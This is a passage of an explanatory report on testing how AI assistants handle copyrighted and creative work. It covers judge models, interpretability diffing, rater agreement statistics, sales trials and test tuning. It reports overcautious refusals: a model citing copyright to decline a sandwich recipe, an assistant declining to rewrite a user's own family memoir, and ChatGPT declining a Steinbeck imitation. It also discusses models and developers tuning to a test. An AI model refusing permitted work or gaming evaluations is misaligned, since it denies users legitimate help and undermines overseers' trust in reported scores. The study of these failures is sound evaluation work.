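Having people grade thousands of long answers is expensive, so testers often have another model do it. Guo and Wolfe had GPT-5 Thinking score each answer five times from 1 to 7, took the median, and counted 6 or 7 as compliant. They also gave the model a short note on what compliance meant for each prompt. To check the notes, they wrote sample answers, had people label them, and looked for cases where the model's scores differed from the labels.

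Creative work is harder to judge, because the judge must detect borrowing that leaves no matching words. Scharrenberg and Sun break the task into smaller questions. For plot, their judge model separately compares the sequence of events, the conflicts and the turning points. It then combines the answers, using weights the researchers chose, into one of five levels, from "clearly different" to "near-identical".

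As a check, the judge scored each of 50 pairs of texts five times. The pairs were written to match particular levels on the ten features, and at least 92% of the scores on each feature were close to the intended level. The judge made its worst mistakes on characters and pastiche, two of the features that matter most for sequels and imitations.

This check shows that the judge can usually recover the level the researchers intended, but not that a court or a copyright lawyer would agree. Scharrenberg and Sun say that legal experts still need to validate the scores. Part of the pastiche test may already need revision. It gives weight to whether a work pays tribute to the original, following an opinion by an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, but the court's April 2026 definition requires a recognisable artistic or creative dialogue.

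A developer could use such a judge to find suspicious outputs and have human reviewers decide the borderline ones. The reviewers should also check a random sample of the outputs the judge passed, because otherwise nobody would notice what it missed.

### Looking inside the model

A tester who sees only a refusal may not know what caused it, as when ChatGPT refused to draw Captain America. Researchers can sometimes investigate the cause by examining the model's internal activity.

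In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared OpenAI's downloadable model GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model to find patterns of activity that only one of them had. One pattern in the OpenAI model controlled copyright refusals. When the researchers strengthened it, the model declined to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, citing copyright. When they weakened it, the model tried to produce texts it would normally have refused to produce, but it mostly made them up and wrote less coherently.

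The pattern therefore controls whether the model refuses without changing what it has memorized. A developer could measure how active the pattern is on permitted requests. A high reading on a Lerner birthday poem would suggest that the model was treating style as copyrighted text. This use is untested, and the finding comes from one fairly small model. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend their method for finding leads that other tests have to confirm.

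### Whether judges agree on what the rules mean

Measuring an error rate requires knowing the right response. If two careful judges disagree about 15% of an assistant's answers, a reported error rate of 6% means little. A developer should therefore check that people agree when they apply the policy before using it to grade a model.

The simplest measure is how often two judges agree, but they will sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ the share expected by chance, then kappa is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

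Suppose two judges agree on 180 of 200 answers, or 90%. If each marks half the answers as compliant, they would agree on 50% by chance, and kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, is 0.8. If each marks 90% as compliant, chance agreement rises to 82%, and kappa is only 0.44. In *SpecEval* (2025), three people and several models judged 60 answers against OpenAI's Model Spec, and kappa was low largely because most answers complied. The models still agreed with each person at least as well as the people agreed with one another. A test of the illustrated policy should therefore include many answers that break it, and testers should report the raw agreement rate alongside kappa.

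In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three models the Model Spec and asked them whether each of 5,000 answers complied with it. Each pair of models agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers. Agreement among all three, corrected for chance, was moderate (kappa = 0.42). The requests were written to force a choice between competing values, so agreement would probably be higher on everyday requests.

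In one of their examples, a user supplied a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust and asked an assistant to rewrite it in modern slang and emojis. The assistant declined. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that the refusal complied with the Model Spec, which lets an assistant push back when a request runs against the user's interests. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that it didn't, because the Model Spec lets users transform their own material. The Model Spec supports both readings, so retraining the assistant wouldn't settle the matter. OpenAI would have to say which instruction takes priority.

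Zhang and colleagues also found that disagreement among assistants can reveal faulty rules. In the scenarios where five OpenAI models differed most, all five broke the Model Spec 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% where they differed least. Some of these failures occurred because no answer could satisfy all the instructions at once.

Vague wording can also lead models to apply a rule inconsistently. He et al. had five models apply 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's principles for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the scenarios. Instructions on how to interpret the rules made the models' judgments more consistent, but they didn't work equally well for every rule, so a developer would have to test each clarification.

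A developer could test the illustrated policy by asking novelists, historians, teachers, copyright lawyers and ordinary readers to choose among the four responses for each of 100 borderline requests. If they disagree over a phrase, the developer could clarify it and try again with new requests. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) mentions similar pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. A panel on creators' work would need enough authors for their disagreements with readers to show up.

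### A trial with real purchases

Researchers could run a randomised trial to test whether a summary reduces an author's sales. They would recruit people who are interested in a new history book but haven't bought it, then show a chapter-by-chapter summary to a randomly chosen half and nothing to the rest. Everyone would then be offered the book at its normal price, to buy with their own money. Because the groups were chosen at random, a large difference in purchases would probably be due to the summary.

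The trial would have to be big. Suppose 10% of people buy the book without the summary and 8% buy it after reading the summary. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which they call 80% power, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. With purchase rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

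For a fall from 10% to 8%, that gives about 3,200 people per group, or 6,400 in total. Smaller effects need far more people:

| Fall in purchases | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 10% to 5% | About 430 |
| 10% to 8% | About 3,200 |
| 10% to 9% | About 13,500 |

A trial that found no difference wouldn't prove the summary harmless. If exactly 10% of each group of 3,200 bought the book, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would still include a fall or a rise of about 1.5 percentage points.

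A third group should get a short summary, because the developer is choosing between a long summary and a short one. Researchers could also measure what users lose with the short one, perhaps by asking how much they would pay for the longer version. Suppose the author loses 20 more sales per 1,000 readers with the long summary, or $60 at $3 a copy, and those readers value the extra detail at 10 cents each, or $100 in total. The trial can provide such figures, but the developer still has to decide how to weigh the author's loss against the readers' gain. It should decide before seeing the results, so that it can't pick a standard its policy already meets.

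### What the trial would miss

An immediate offer can't measure all of a summary's effects. Some people might buy the book a month later or recommend it to a friend, while others might have borrowed it from a library whether or not they read the summary. A follow-up survey could detect some of this. Recruits may also differ from people who ask an assistant for summaries. A company could instead randomise real users, much as Agarwal and Sen randomised who saw Google's AI answers. It would then have to track those users' purchases, which raises privacy problems, or only count clicks on a link to a bookshop.

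The effect on sequels is harder to test because researchers can't offer readers an unpublished book such as *The Winds of Winter*. They could instead work with a novelist who has finished the next volume of a series but not released it. With her permission, they would give some fans a machine-written continuation first, then compare how many of them and how many other fans later bought her book. Authors who agreed might be unusually relaxed about machine-written sequels or unusually confident of their readers' loyalty. That would matter little for measuring sales, but it would make the trial a poor guide to how other authors would feel.

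An ordinary trial can't measure market dilution, because if thousands of new AI-written romances draw readers away from older ones, people in both groups face the same crowded market. Researchers would have to vary the supply of such books across whole genres or shops, and few booksellers would agree to that. A purchase trial also can't measure objections unrelated to sales, such as the fan-fiction writer's objection to a reader continuing her story with ChatGPT. Researchers could ask creators which outputs they object to and why, but the answers wouldn't show which objections an assistant ought to respect.

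### Tuning to the test

A developer that publishes a score has a reason to raise it by the easiest means. Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* calls for developers to report how well their models follow their specifications, but warns that this could lead them to make rules vague or leave out the difficult ones. A rule to "respect creators", for example, is easier to satisfy than one that limits chapter summaries of new books. Testers should therefore compare each new version of the policy with the last and ask why any precise rule is missing.

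A model can also be trained too closely to the test. If it has practised on thousands of prompts containing "in the style of", it may learn to react to those words. Counting refusals would also miss cases like ChatGPT declining to imitate John Steinbeck and then writing about the Depression anyway. An outside group could keep some prompts secret, write new ones about books published after the model's training, and include conversations in which the user asks for a long summary one chapter at a time.

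Chan adds that even an accurate percentage can be hard to interpret, because a low score may mean that the behaviour is difficult to train, not that the developer made little effort. He recommends that developers also publish results from real use and describe serious failures. For creators' work, a developer could publish both error rates for each type of request, with examples of wrongly refused users and of summaries that could substitute for the original. It would need to update this information often, since ChatGPT stopped imitating dead authors within two weeks of the July 2026 audit.
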